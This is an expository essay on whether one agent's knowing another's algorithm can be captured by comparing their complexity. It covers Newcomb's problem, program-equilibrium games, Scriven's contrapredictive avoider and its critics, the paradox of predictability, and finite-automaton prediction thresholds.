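# What it means for one agent to know another agent's algorithm, and whether comparing their complexity captures it

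## The question and the ideas it needs

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, and game theory studies what happens when the outcome depends on the choices of several agents. In many problems in both fields, one agent knows another. For example, a predictor knows what a person will pick, or two computer programs know each other's source code. Knowing another agent can mean having its full source code, being able to say what it will do next, or only guessing its moves correctly more often than chance. Philosophers, logicians and computer scientists have tried to define this relation precisely. One recurring idea is that an agent can know only agents less complex than itself. In what follows, an agent is a program that receives an input and returns an action.

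### Two problems that start from knowledge

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known problem of this sort, and the philosopher Robert Nozick made it famous. *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (Gardner, 1974) includes Nozick's restatement of it. One box holds $1,000, and a second holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A person may take both boxes or only the second. A Being has already predicted the choice and put the million in the second box only if it expected the person to take that box alone. Someone who takes only the second box gets $1,000,000 if the Being was right and nothing if it was wrong, while someone who takes both gets $1,000 if it was right and $1,001,000 if it was wrong.

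People who take only one box almost certainly find the million in it, which favours taking one box. But the million is already there or it isn't, and either way taking both boxes adds $1,000, which favours taking both. Of the first 148 readers who wrote in, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured both.

Nozick was vague about the Being's knowledge. The Being might be a graduate student from another planet who measures the state of people's brains, or it might be God. Nozick gives no figure for its accuracy, saying only that the chooser has "enormous confidence" in it. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008) assumes 90 per cent for the sake of calculation, but Lewis (1979) showed in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that the puzzle arises at a much lower accuracy. Suppose the prediction is right with probability p whichever choice the person makes. Taking one box is then worth p ×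 $1,000,000 on average, and taking both is worth (1 − p) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking one box is worth more when p exceeds 0.5005, and above that the two arguments conflict.

Lewis also dropped the requirement that the predictor have a mind. It is enough for the million to depend on the result of some process, if that result could support a prediction. His main example is simulation, which means building a replica of the person, putting it in a replica of the situation, and seeing what it does. So Newcomb's problem can arise from a process that is right 50.1 per cent of the time, which hardly anyone would describe as knowing the person.

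A program for the problem has to be more definite about where the prediction comes from:

```
def newcomb(agent):
    prediction = agent()
    second_box = 1000000 if prediction == "one" else 0
    choice = agent()
    return second_box if choice == "one" else second_box + 1000
```

The online writer cousin_it used a program of this shape in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, with a world that calls the agent and returns a payoff. The first call to `agent()` does all the predictor's work. It costs nothing, takes no time and cannot fail. Anyone who replaces that line with a predictor that holds only the agent's code, and has a limited number of steps to spend, must say what the predictor does with the code. (The agent may even have more computing power than its predictor, the case behind *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*.)

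In the Prisoner's Dilemma two players each cooperate (C) or defect (D). With the payoffs used here, the first number in each cell goes to the player who picks the row:

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| C | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| D | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the other player does, a switch from C to D earns the switcher 1 and costs the other player 2, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) describes the trade. If both reason this way, both end with 1 where they could have had 2. In a program game the players don't choose moves directly. Each submits a program, and each program receives the other's program as input:

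```
def dilemma(A, B):
    move_A = A(code_of(B))
    move_B = B(code_of(A))
    return payoff[move_A, move_B]
```

Lewis regarded Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma as one problem, since each prisoner can serve as a rough replica of the other. When the two are written as programs, though, the Newcomb predictor receives the agent's move, while each player in the dilemma receives only the other's source code and may or may not be able to work out the move from it.

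### Code, policy and action

An agent's code is the text of its program. Its policy is the function from inputs to actions that the code computes, and its action is what it does on one particular input. The code determines the policy, and the policy and an input together determine the action. But infinitely many policies can produce the same action on that input, and infinitely many programs can compute the same policy, since adding a comment or an idle line changes the code without changing the policy.

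*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) distinguishes code from policy in its definition of the program game, where each program "induces" a function, possibly randomized, from the opponent's program to a move. If a program never halts, the definition allows it to be assigned a default move such as D. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) instead admits only programs that halt when run on one another.

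Two programs with the same policy earn the same payoff against any given opponent that does not read their code. But their code affects what other agents can find out about them. In the discussion of *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, a reader pointed out that, with finite resources, what one can prove about a program may differ from what one can prove about another program that computes the same function. An agent could therefore know one program's policy but be unable to work out that another program has the same policy.

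An agent can also have partial knowledge of another agent's code. Duclaux and colleagues model this with programs that receive, instead of the opponent's text, a belief that assigns a probability to each program the opponent might have submitted. If the belief puts all the probability on the true program, this is equivalent to reading the text. If the belief is the same for every opponent, it gives the program no information about which one it faces.

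### Measures of complexity

This report uses four measures of complexity. One is the number of states in a finite automaton, a machine that is always in one of a fixed number of internal conditions, called states. The current state and the input determine the machine's output and its next state. An automaton with more states can keep track of more of its past.

The description length of B, written K(B), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs B. A million zeros have a small K because a one-line loop prints them. The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a K close to a million. The conditional description length, K(B|A), is the length of the shortest program that outputs B when given A. If A contains a copy of B, K(B|A) is close to zero, since the program only has to point to the copy.

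Running time is the number of steps between input and action. The agent that wants to know has a corresponding budget, which is the steps, memory or proof length it can use before it must act. Duclaux and colleagues include such a limit in their programs, which search for proofs only up to length k.

An algorithm can be high on one of these measures and low on another. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) treats time, memory and program length as separate resources. It gives the example of a table that lists every possible history of a conversation with the right reply to each. The table is finite and using it only requires looking up the reply, but it would not fit inside the observable universe. Aaronson also warns that small differences, such as that between n steps and 2n steps, depend heavily on how one models the machine. If A counted as knowing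 B when A was just slightly bigger, whether A knew B would also depend heavily on that choice of model.

### HashBot

A running example, HashBot, shows how much the measures can differ. A hash function is a fixed procedure that turns any text into a string of set length, say 256 bits. The same text always gives the same string, but the string looks random. HashBot plays the Prisoner's Dilemma by hashing a fixed starting value, hashing the result, and so on 10¹⁵ times. It cooperates if the last bit of the final result is 1 and defects if it is 0.

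```
def hashbot(opponent):
    x = 0
    for i in range(10**15):
        x = h(x)
    return x % 2
```

Without the extra spaces and long names, this code is about fifty characters, or about 400 bits, if the programming language already includes the hash function `h`. At 10⁹ hashes a second, the loop takes 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days.

An opponent with an hour to decide can understand every line of HashBot's code and still predict its move no better than chance. The opponent can learn from the code that HashBot never uses its input, so its policy is constant and it plays like one of two trivial programs, "always cooperate" or "always defect". After 11.6 days of computing, the opponent could record which one in a single bit, but HashBot's code and any measure of its complexity would not have changed.

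| Measure | Value for HashBot |
|---|---|
| Number of states | 1, in the smallest automaton with the same policy |
| Description length | at most a few hundred bits |
| Conditional description length, given an agent that holds the code | close to 0 |
| Running time | 10¹⁵ hashes |

The opponent apparently couldn't buy a million computers and finish in a second, because each hash needs the result of the one before. Blocki, Lee and Zhou (2020) proved a version of this in *On the Security of Proofs of Sequential Work in a Post-Quantum World*. An attacker with N − 1 rounds cannot compute N hashes in a row, even with many quantum queries in every round, except with a probability that shrinks as the hash output gets longer. For HashBot's 10¹⁵ hashes and 256-bit strings, their quantum bound on this probability is above 1, so it excludes nothing. The bound they report for ordinary computers is much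 tighter, roughly q²/2²⁵⁶ for q hash evaluations, or about 10⁻¹⁷ when q is 10³⁰.

These theorems apply to the whole output of an idealised random function. For a real hash function, or for the last bit alone, it is an assumption that no shortcut exists. Cryptographers make similar assumptions. *Verifiable Homomorphic Linear Combinations in Multi-Instance Time-Lock Puzzles* (2024) defines a class of functions for which repeating the basic step is the fastest way to compute the answer, and gives repeated squaring as a candidate that is "widely believed" to belong to it. If the assumption holds, "more computing power" is ambiguous, because a faster processor would compute HashBot's move sooner but adding more processors of the same speed would not.

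The standard logical account of knowledge does not work well for HashBot. It represents what an agent knows by the possible worlds that the agent cannot rule out. Halpern and Pucella explain in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* that agents therefore know every logical consequence of what they know. HashBot's move follows from its code, so on this account everyone who has read the code knows the move at once. One repair they examine is algorithmic knowledge, on which an agent knows a statement if, roughly, her own algorithm answers "Yes" when asked about it.

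Mathematicians draw a similar distinction for numbers. In 2011 the largest known prime was 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1. The phrase "the first prime larger than that" also describes exactly one number, and a program could in principle find it, yet nobody would have called it a known prime. Aaronson suggests the difference is that we have an efficient method for producing the digits of a known prime, meaning one whose number of steps grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of digits. This definition doesn't directly apply to HashBot, which is a single program rather than a family of problems of growing size. We can instead ask whether an opponent can compute the move within a fixed time, which the opponent with two weeks can do and the opponent with an hour can't.

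### Criteria and tests

The proposals for what it takes for an agent A to know an agent B come down to five:

- Complexity comparison: A can know B only if, or exactly when, A exceeds B in some bounded measure such as states, program length or running time.
- Short description: A knows B to the extent that K(B|A) is small.
- Proof: A knows a fact about B if A can find a proof of it within A's budget.
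- Ability: A knows a fact about B if A can answer questions about it or make its own action depend on it.
- Simulation: A knows B if A can run B on the relevant input and get its action within A's budget.

Some of these already have working examples among programs that read each other. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses agents that look for a proof about their opponent, agents that run their opponent, and simpler agents that only check whether the two programs' texts are equal.

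Four tests will help to judge the criteria.

The error test checks whether a criterion excludes a model that is systematically wrong. For example, an agent might simulate B perfectly and then report the opposite move. It holds B's entire code and finishes on time, but every prediction it makes is false. The agent acts on these false predictions, although someone who knew about the reversal could correct them. A criterion that counts only stored information, or only size, will rate this agent as highly as one that is always right.

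The budget test, which comes from HashBot, is whether A can use its knowledge before it has to act. A criterion may reasonably count A as knowing something it can't yet use, such as the text of a program it has no time to run. But the criterion fails the test if it also counts A as knowing the program's move.

A criterion passes the object test if it specifies whether A knows B's code, B's policy, or B's action on one input. The person who spent an hour reading HashBot knows its code and one general fact about its policy. A friend who has only heard the result knows HashBot's action on one input and may never have seen the code.

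The last test, mutual knowledge, is whether A can know B while B knows A. Any criterion that requires A to exceed B on a single scale rules this out by definition, because two agents cannot each be larger than the other. A criterion that requires A only to be at least as large as B would allow it when the two are equal. The standard models of rational choice tend to hide the difficulty. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes them as making the agent larger than its environment and uncertain only about which environment it is in, never about what follows from a given one. Two such agents could not each be part of the other's environment. Yet the dilemma program above treats its players alike and gives each the other's code, and they could be two copies of one program. It may turn out that such players cannot know each other, but that would have to be shown by argument, not assumed in the definition.

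## Predictors and agents that try not to be predicted, from the 1950s

The first argument to make knowledge of another agent depend on relative computing power grew out of a debate about determinism, in which philosophers asked whether a perfect scientist could predict everything people do. Karl Popper presented a paper on prediction in physics in November 1948, according to the Online Archive of California, and published a longer version in 1950. He stressed that a predicting computer is itself a physical system. Takács recounts that Popper argued such a machine could not predict itself, using Kurt Gödel's theorem that certain systems of mathematics always leave some formula unprovable. From 1960, Donald MacKay argued that a person who has not yet made a choice cannot believe anyone's prediction of it.

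Scriven added a limit on inference to Popper's limit on computers and MacKay's limit on belief. He argued in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965) that in some situations the predictor cannot even derive a correct prediction, let alone announce one. Philosophers were already debating the paper in May 1963, when Patrick Suppes commented on it at a meeting. His remarks were published as *On an Example of Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1964).

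### Doing the opposite

Scriven started from predictions that defeat themselves. For example, an insurer refuses to cover a driver because of his terrible record. The refusal shows the driver that the insurer expects another accident, so he drives more carefully and the prediction fails.

Scriven then considered a case in which the prediction is not disclosed. Suppose someone suspects that a predictor is at work and wants to prove it wrong. If he chooses at random among n options, the predictor will be right one time in n. But if he can work out the prediction, he can choose something else and surprise the predictor every time. If the surprise is worth u to him, he gains u/n over choosing at random, or u/2 with two options.

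Scriven called an agent with a strong enough motive of this kind contrapredictive. Each option has a value to the agent when the predictor foresees it, and an unforeseen choice adds the bonus u. The agent is contrapredictive if u is greater than the difference in value between the best and worst options. If two options are worth 10 and 7, a bonus of 4 is enough, because the worse one is worth 11 when the predictor expects the better one. Later writers called this agent the avoider. Scriven's proof about it runs as follows.

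1. The predictor has a body of information I about the avoider, including any laws or skills that it uses to turn data into predictions.
2. The avoider knows that the predictor has I, and can work out what I implies about the coming choice before having to make it.
3. Suppose that I implies that the avoider will choose option m, and that this is true.
4. The predictor is rational and so predicts m. The avoider draws the same conclusion from I and so knows the prediction.
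5. The avoider picks another option, which contradicts step 3.

So I implies either a false prediction or no prediction. Collecting more data doesn't help the predictor, because the proof assumes the avoider has the same data.

The predictor can't succeed by working out its prediction and then reversing it, because the avoider duplicates the predictor's final answer, however many reversals came before it. A third person watching them both could predict the outcome, but not if the avoider also knows what this person knows and wants to prove him wrong. With n options, an avoider can defeat n − 1 predictors at once. Scriven thought the avoider could also be a computer, since the motive would be simple to program. He applied the result to God as well, who could know what people will do only by hiding what he knows from them or by taking away their power to act against it.

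### The reply: both sides cannot finish

Step 2 gives the avoider enough time to finish the predictor's calculation. The argument also needs a predictor with enough time to finish its own, which Scriven never stated. Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), pointed out that these two requirements depend on each other. (This is the same David Lewis who later argued that the Prisoner's Dilemma is a Newcomb problem.)

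Let p be the predictor's budget and a the avoider's. The predictor has to follow whatever the avoider computes, so the budget it needs is some function f(a). The avoider has to follow whatever the predictor computes, so it needs g(p). Scriven's proof requires a pair of budgets for which both of these hold:

p ≥ f(a)  and  a ≥ g(p)

If the left inequality fails, the predictor ran out of time, so we can't tell whether a better one would have succeeded. If the right one fails, the avoider never learns the prediction and can't defy it. The Compatibility Premise is Lewis and Richardson's name for the assumption that both inequalities can hold at once. They found no reason to accept it, and saw the strange conclusion it leads to as a reason to reject it.

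They left f and g unspecified. In the simplest case, each side must run the other's whole calculation and then take at least one more step, so p ≥ a + 1 and a ≥ p + 1. Together these give p ≥ p + 2, which no number satisfies.

For example, suppose an avoider must turn left or right, has 1,000 steps to decide, and turns left if it runs out. A predictor with 10,000 steps can run the avoider's program until the avoider uses up its steps simulating the predictor, and so correctly predict left. If the avoider has 10,000 steps and the predictor has 1,000, the predictor runs out first and has to guess. The avoider then simulates the predictor to the end, finds the guess and does the opposite. If they have the same number of steps, neither finishes simulating the other, and the predictor's guess is right only by chance.

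So for every avoider that can do only a limited amount of calculation, there could be a predictor powerful enough to predict it, and for every such predictor there could be an avoider powerful enough to escape. Scriven wanted something stronger, a single avoider that no possible predictor could predict. Lewis and Richardson thought an ambiguity made this look plausible. "Both can in principle do enough calculation" may mean that each could outdo any given opponent, which is true, or that both could finish their calculations when facing each other, which is the Compatibility Premise.

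Scriven could instead have let the avoider calculate without limit until it finished. Such an avoider would defeat every predictor with a finite limit. But if an avoider can be unlimited, so can a predictor. If either of two unlimited agents finished, the other could eventually finish too, and the Compatibility Premise would be true. So if the premise is false, both must calculate for ever, and Lewis and Richardson denied that anyone can do that even in principle.

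### Agents that do not resist

The exchange supports comparing the complexity of A and B when B is determined to escape prediction and has to work out the prediction for itself. A can then be sure of B's action only if A can out-compute B, because B uses its computing budget to work out what A will predict. If B doesn't do this, the inequality a ≥ g(p) no longer applies and only the predictor's requirement remains.

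Scriven accepted that his theorem does not cover people who have no motive to avoid being predicted. A compulsive person, or a rational and benevolent one, may be predictable even after hearing the prediction. HashBot is an extreme case of an agent without this motive. Its move takes a lot of computation to work out, but HashBot does not make the move harder to compute when it faces a stronger predictor.

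A version of HashBot whose last line throws away the result and always cooperates would still take 11.6 days to move, but a reader of the code could predict the move in seconds. A predictor with far less computing power than the agent can therefore know exactly what the agent will do. A weaker predictor can also succeed in Newcomb's problem when the agent isn't trying to prove it wrong. Relative computing power therefore determines who can predict an agent only when the agent tries to avoid prediction, as Scriven's does, and not when it is indifferent to being known.

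An avoider can also make a predictor correct by accident. Scriven noticed that overestimating the other side is risky. Suppose the predictor has little data and predicts that the avoider will go left, but the avoider thinks the predictor has better data and will predict that it goes right. The avoider then goes left, and the prediction is correct. The prediction would fail if the avoider found out how little the predictor knew.

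### When the avoider hears the prediction

In Scriven's version, the avoider has to work out the prediction. If the predictor has to tell the avoider instead, it no longer matters which of them has the larger budget. Ismael's *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (2019) describes a box with a red light and a green light. When someone feeds it a prediction of which light it will flash, it flashes the other. The box could be little more than a switch, and the predictor would still be wrong every time, however much information, time and computing power it had.

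This counts against the complexity comparison from the other direction, since the simpler agent defeats an opponent of any size. The predictor can know the box's code and its policy, which is to return the opposite of the input, but it can't supply an input that matches the output.

Whether a correct announcement exists depends on the agent's policy. An announced action x is correct only if the policy returns x when it receives x. No such x exists for the box. Every x is correct for an agent that always takes the announced action, and exactly one is correct for HashBot, whose policy is constant.

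Predictions about groups work the same way. The social scientist Herbert Simon had shown that a pollster can sometimes publish an exact forecast that comes true even though voters react to it. Scriven replied that there may be no such forecast if the voters' reaction jumps at 50 per cent. Suppose a candidate would get 55 per cent of the vote, but 10 per cent of the electorate will desert him if a poll shows him winning. A forecast above 50 then produces 45 and any other forecast produces 55, so no published figure can be right. If only 3 per cent would desert him, the pollster can publish 52 and be right.

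In *Actions, predictions, and books of life* (1968), Alvin Goldman imagined a man reading a book that describes his whole life. In some deterministic worlds the book stays correct even though he has read it, which requires his reaction to each page to agree with what is written there. A reader with the box's policy would falsify the first prediction he read.

### Predictors inside and outside the world

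The later literature calls this the paradox of predictability. Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote in 1814 that an intelligence that knew all the forces in nature and the positions of all its parts could calculate the entire future. If the world is deterministic, this intelligence should be able to predict what the box with two lights will do, but if it tells the box its prediction, the prediction will be wrong.

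The usual first step is to ask whether the intelligence is inside or outside the universe. Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, explains that an intelligence outside the universe could predict the box without trouble, since its prediction would not be an event in the universe that could reach the box. The box is no harder to calculate from inside, but an intelligence there has to make its prediction as a physical event, and the box can respond to that event.

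Philosophers disagree about whether the inside case needs further explanation. Ismael thinks it does, and argues that no part of the universe could have the information Laplace's intelligence needs. Under Newton's laws, any list of past events is compatible with different futures, because something not on the list might interfere. The intelligence would have to know that its list was complete, and local observation cannot establish that. Under relativity, what happens an hour from now can depend on signals that have not yet reached the predictor. *Laplace Meets Gödel* (Ismael 2024) extends the conclusion to every physical theory.

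Garrett and Joaquin (2021), in *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*, reply that the paradox gives no reason to rule out a perfect predictor. In their example, a speaker claims to predict correctly that someone will eat eggs the next morning, but adds that the person will decide against eggs because of the prediction. This claim contradicts itself whether or not the world is deterministic and however much the speaker knows. Dorst agrees that the situation is logically impossible but still wants to know what stops the intelligence. He favours Ismael's earlier proposal that the laws of nature are patterns in the whole of history, including the future. The laws would then depend partly on events that have not happened yet, such as what the box does.

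Garrett and Joaquin's answer seems sufficient for the question of knowing another agent's algorithm. The predictor doesn't need the state of the universe to know how the box works, because the box's rule is one line long. Ismael's point about missing information may be a good reason to doubt Laplace, but a predictor with complete information would still fail to predict the box.

Victor Gijsbers proposed another diagnosis, which Rummens (2022) reports and disputes in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*. Gijsbers constructed a case in which the outcome is undecidable, meaning that no general procedure can settle it, and claimed that undecidability explains every version of the paradox. Rummens accepts the case but not the generalisation. If the predictor refuses to answer or falls back on a fixed routine, it has failed to predict correctly, yet everyone can still work out what will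 happen. The box with two lights supports his objection, because anyone who knows that the predictor will say "red" also knows that the box will flash green.

The paradox does not refute determinism either. The box runs on a fixed rule throughout, and its behaviour follows from that rule and the input. Takács concludes from the paradox that an omniscient predictor cannot exist in any sense and that determinism contradicts itself. Scriven himself thought his result ruled out only equating determinism with predictability, since one could still explain the avoider's choice exactly after the event. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) denies that the paradox shows anything about whether deterministic systems are predictable.

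A predictor inside the world can still be right if it doesn't reveal its prediction. Rummens allows that it may work out the correct action and store that prediction in memory, where the prediction is both physical and true. But if the predictor acts on the prediction, the other agent may infer it from what the predictor does, as the driver did from the insurer's refusal. Scriven advised a predictor with good secret data to wait to use them until there was a great deal to gain, since an opponent who notices will adjust or start choosing at random. The Being in Newcomb's problem avoids this by acting on its prediction inside a closed box, where the person cannot see.

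## How much larger a predictor must be: results on finite automata, 1985 to 2010

Lewis and Richardson did not say how much more computing a predictor needs than an agent that tries to avoid prediction, but game theorists later worked this out for one kind of machine, the finite automaton. In their results, the two play the same game many times, and the predictor has to work out the opponent's next move from its past moves, without being given a description of the opponent at the start.

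### Automata in a repeated game

When a finite automaton plays a repeated game, its input is the opponent's latest move. It begins in a fixed state, and its current state alone determines its own move. Its size is its number of states. For example, tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and then copies the opponent's previous move, needs two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting.

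Neyman's 1997 survey, *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, also describes a strategy's size without mentioning machines, as the number of different ways the strategy can continue after some history of play. The smallest automaton for the strategy has that many states. Tit-for-tat can continue in two ways, depending on the opponent's last move.

The simplest game for studying prediction is matching pennies. Each player shows 0 or 1, and player 2 wins a point from player 1 if the two match and loses a point to player 1 if they differ, so the game is zero-sum. If player 1 tosses a fair coin each time, player 2 will match player 1's choice half the time, whatever it does. If player 2 could see each move in advance, it would match every time.

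In the repeated version, player 1 chooses an automaton with k states and player 2 chooses one with m states. They may choose at random, but must do so before the first round and can't switch afterwards. There are only k × m pairs of states, so play must eventually enter a cycle, and each player's average payoff per round is well defined. How large does m have to be for player 2 to do about as well as if it saw player 1's moves in advance?

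### A polynomial advantage

Having k² states, or even k¹⁰, gives player 2 no advantage in the limit. Ben-Porath (1993) proved in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* that as both automata grow, the value of a repeated zero-sum game approaches the value of playing it once, even if one automaton's size is a polynomial function of the other's. In matching pennies, player 2's success rate approaches one half. The same holds whenever player 2's number of states, m, grows more slowly than any exponential function of k.

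In the proof, player 1 uses a simple strategy. Suppose k is 1,000 and m is 1,000,000. Player 1 tosses a coin 1,000 times and builds an automaton that ignores player 2 and plays the results in order, one per state, over and over.

Player 2's automaton begins each run through the sequence in one of its million states. From any given state, it is guessing the results of 1,000 coin tosses, and its chance of getting at least 600 right is below e⁻²⁰, or about two in a billion. The chance that it gets at least 600 right from even one of the million states is therefore at most about 0.2 per cent.

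Player 2 doesn't learn the sequence, even after seeing it many times, because an automaton can remember only which state it is in. An automaton with a million states can store about 20 bits, and the sequence has 1,000. Player 1 only has to remember its place in the sequence, because the sequence itself is part of its code. Player 2 has to store what it learns in its current state, and it needs 2ᵏ states to store k arbitrary bits, so the required size grows exponentially.

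### The threshold for prediction

Neyman and Spencer (2008), in *Complexity and Effective Prediction*, which a journal published in 2010, found how fast m must grow. Let |I| be the number of moves that player 1 has in each round and |J| the number that player 2 has. For player 2 to do about as well as if it saw every move in advance, whatever the payoffs of the game, m must be near

min(|I|, |J|)ᵏ

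or larger. More exactly, as k grows, (log m)/k must not stay below the logarithm of min(|I|, |J|). The smaller number is enough because player 2 can guess either its opponent's move or its own best reply, whichever has fewer possibilities.

In matching pennies both players have two moves, so for k = 20 the threshold is near 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 states. In rock-paper-scissors it is near 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion.

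Player 2's success doesn't jump at 2ᵏ states. With about 1.999ᵏ states it still wins nearly every round, although 1.999ᵏ becomes a tiny fraction of 2ᵏ as k grows. If player 2 has only 1.5ᵏ states, player 1 can keep winning some fixed share of the rounds. Neyman and Spencer left open how well player 2 can do at each size below 2ᵏ.

An earlier construction in Neyman's survey shows how player 2 can use so many states. For k = 20 it works as follows.

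1. Player 2's automaton contains a long list of blocks, each of which is a random guess at player 1's next 20 moves.
2. Player 2 plays the best reply to each guessed move. After a wrong guess it goes on to the next block.
3. If all 20 guesses are right, player 1 has made 20 moves and is about to make another. It has only 20 states, so it must have been in one of them twice.
4. Player 2 jumps back to the point in the block where player 1 was last in its current state. If it jumps to the right place, the same moves repeat and player 2 wins every round from then on.

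The automaton also has to guess which of 20 places to jump to. Each block therefore succeeds with probability at least 1/(20 × 2²⁰), or about one in 21 million. With 63 million blocks, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 95 per cent. At 20 states per block, this requires 1.26 billion states, and player 2 may lose tens of millions of rounds before it finds one that succeeds. Neyman and Spencer reduced the number of states by keeping blocks that contain a few wrong guesses.

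These theorems describe what happens as k grows, so 2²⁰ is only a guide for k = 20. *Playing odds and evens with finite automata* (Makarov, 2020) studies a stricter task, in which one fixed automaton must win all but finitely many rounds against every opponent with k states. A method by Ben-Porath tests every possible opponent and takes k²ᵏ⁺² × 2ᵏ states, or about 5 × 10⁶⁰ for k = 20. Makarov could reduce this to 2ᵏ times a polynomial in k because player 2 needs to account only for how the opponent behaves while losing.

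Makarov also proved that about 2ᵏ states are necessary. When k = 20, some opponents go round a ring of 20 states as long as they keep losing. The moves on the ring can form 52,377 different patterns, counting rotations as the same pattern and excluding those that repeat a shorter one. To keep winning, player 2 must match the pattern by going round its own ring of at least 20 states. Player 2's rings for different patterns can't share a state, because after a win, its current state determines its next one. So player 2 needs at least 20 × 52,377 = 1,047,540 states.

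### When the opponent is known

If player 2's designer knows which automaton it will face, 20 states are enough. Player 2 can keep track of the opponent's state:

```
def play_against(A):
    state = A.start
    while True:
        move = best_reply(A.move(state))
        play(move)
        state = A.next(state, move)
```

This program does not take the opponent's moves as input. It starts from the opponent's initial state and uses its own moves to compute each state that follows, so it needs no more states than the opponent has. In games where a move affects the opponent's later behaviour, the best reply must account for that effect, but player 2 still needs to track only the opponent's state.

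*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) proves a similar result for agents with limited memory. If the opponents' strategies are known and depend only on the last κ rounds, some best reply also depends only on the last κ rounds.

Makarov also considers a designer who knows everything about the opponent except its starting state. At most k² states are then enough, and tests on automata with one to four states suggest that k may be. For a 20-state opponent in matching pennies, the requirements are:

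| What player 2's designer knows | States needed to win all but finitely many rounds |
|---|---|
| The whole automaton | at most 20 |
| Everything except the starting state | at most 400 |
| Only that it has 20 states | at least 1,047,540 |

The opponent could be the same automaton in every row, but Player 2 needs more states when it has more to find out during the game. The exponential threshold therefore measures the capacity needed to identify an unknown opponent by playing against it, rather than how large an agent must be to know a particular opponent.

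Having enough states doesn't guarantee success either. An automaton with two million states that plays 0 in all of them would lose every round to an opponent that always plays 1.

The number of states also leaves out the work of designing the automaton. If HashBot played matching pennies, it would make the same move every round, and a one-state automaton could match it every time. But the designer would have to compute the last bit of the hash, which takes 11.6 days, or guess it. An automaton that copies the opponent's previous move needs only two states and matches HashBot from the second round on, without needing HashBot's code.

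### Too small to use what it knows

A player can also know its opponent completely and still be too small to benefit. Renault, Scarsini and Tomala (2007), in *Playing off-line games with bounded rationality*, studied a game in which both players fix all their moves in advance. Player 2 knows player 1's sequence when choosing its own, but its own must repeat after at most m moves.

Suppose m is 20 and player 1 keeps repeating a sequence of 23 moves, eleven 0s followed by twelve 1s. Because 23 is a prime number, each position in player 2's shorter sequence eventually coincides with every position in player 1's. Player 2 can't do better than always playing 1, which is right in 12 rounds out of 23, or 52 per cent. If player 2 had the same knowledge of player 1 but could use a sequence of 23 moves, it would be right every time.

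Renault and colleagues proved that player 1 can always protect itself in roughly this way if its sequence may be up to twice as long as player 2's. But this depends on player 2 not seeing player 1's moves. If it could, the two-state automaton that copies player 1's previous move would be right in 21 of 23 rounds.

An automaton that can observe its opponent's moves may still be too small to predict them. Neyman showed that if m log m is much smaller than k, player 1 has a single repeating sequence that works against every m-state automaton in the limit. Even if player 1 published this sequence in matching pennies, player 2 would win only about half the rounds. So an agent's size can limit how it uses its knowledge of another agent, even when that knowledge is complete.

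### Other ways to measure size

How much larger a predictor must be depends partly on how we measure size, as Neyman (2006) points out in *Recent Developments in Learning and Competition with Finite Automata (Extended Abstract)*. The difference between 20 and 1,048,576 states is much smaller when measured in bits of memory, because a computer needs 5 bits to record which of 20 states it is in and 20 bits to record which of 1,048,576.

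Running time gives another picture. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (2026) describes earlier work that gave a polynomial-time algorithm for learning approximately optimal play against any finite automaton with random transitions between states. This doesn't contradict Ben-Porath. A program with 1,000 bits of memory can be in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different states, so a program that runs in polynomial time can correspond to an exponentially large automaton. (Such a program may also be very short, since a loop can generate all the guesses.)

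Another common measure is recall, the number of past rounds on which a player's move can depend. In matching pennies there are 4ᵏ possible records of the last k rounds, so a strategy with recall k needs at most 4ᵏ states. Ehud Lehrer proved in 1988 that player 2 gains nothing in the limit if its recall grows more slowly than any exponential function of player 1's recall. Bavly and Peretz (2019), in *Limits of correlation in repeated games with bounded memory*, report that with some exponential advantage in recall, a player can do as well as if it saw the others' moves in advance. Peretz (2012), in *The strategic value of recall*, gives an explicit formula for the limiting value of the two-player game.

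Renault and colleagues found that when neither player can see the other's moves, having just one more round of recall than player 2 lets player 1 do almost as well in matching pennies as if it played at random. This resembles their result about sequences of twice the length, because one extra round doubles the longest sequence of 0s and 1s that a player can produce before the sequence repeats.

With three players, comparing one player's size with another's may not show who can predict whom. Two players with short recall can sometimes coordinate their moves so that a third can't exploit them, even if its recall is several times longer. Bavly and Peretz proved that this coordination becomes negligible if the third player's recall grows faster than linearly with theirs.

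These results all assume a fixed limit on automaton size. Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, distinguish them from models in which computation is unlimited but reduces a player's payoff. Baskov (2019), in *Equilibrium payoffs in repeated two-player zero-sum games of finite automata*, deducts an amount from each player's payoff for every state. As the deduction per state approaches zero, the value of the repeated game approaches the value of playing once, so neither side gains a lasting advantage from prediction. This fits the exponential threshold, since each state that player 1 adds roughly doubles the number that player 2 would need.

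### Cooperation when the number of rounds is fixed

Limits on size can also help both players. Suppose two players know that they will play the Prisoner's Dilemma exactly 100 times. In the last round, neither has a reason to cooperate, because no later round remains in which the other could respond. Both therefore defect in round 100, which removes the reason to cooperate in round 99, and so on back to the first round. Without limits on the players' strategies, every equilibrium leads to defection throughout. (An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing its own.)

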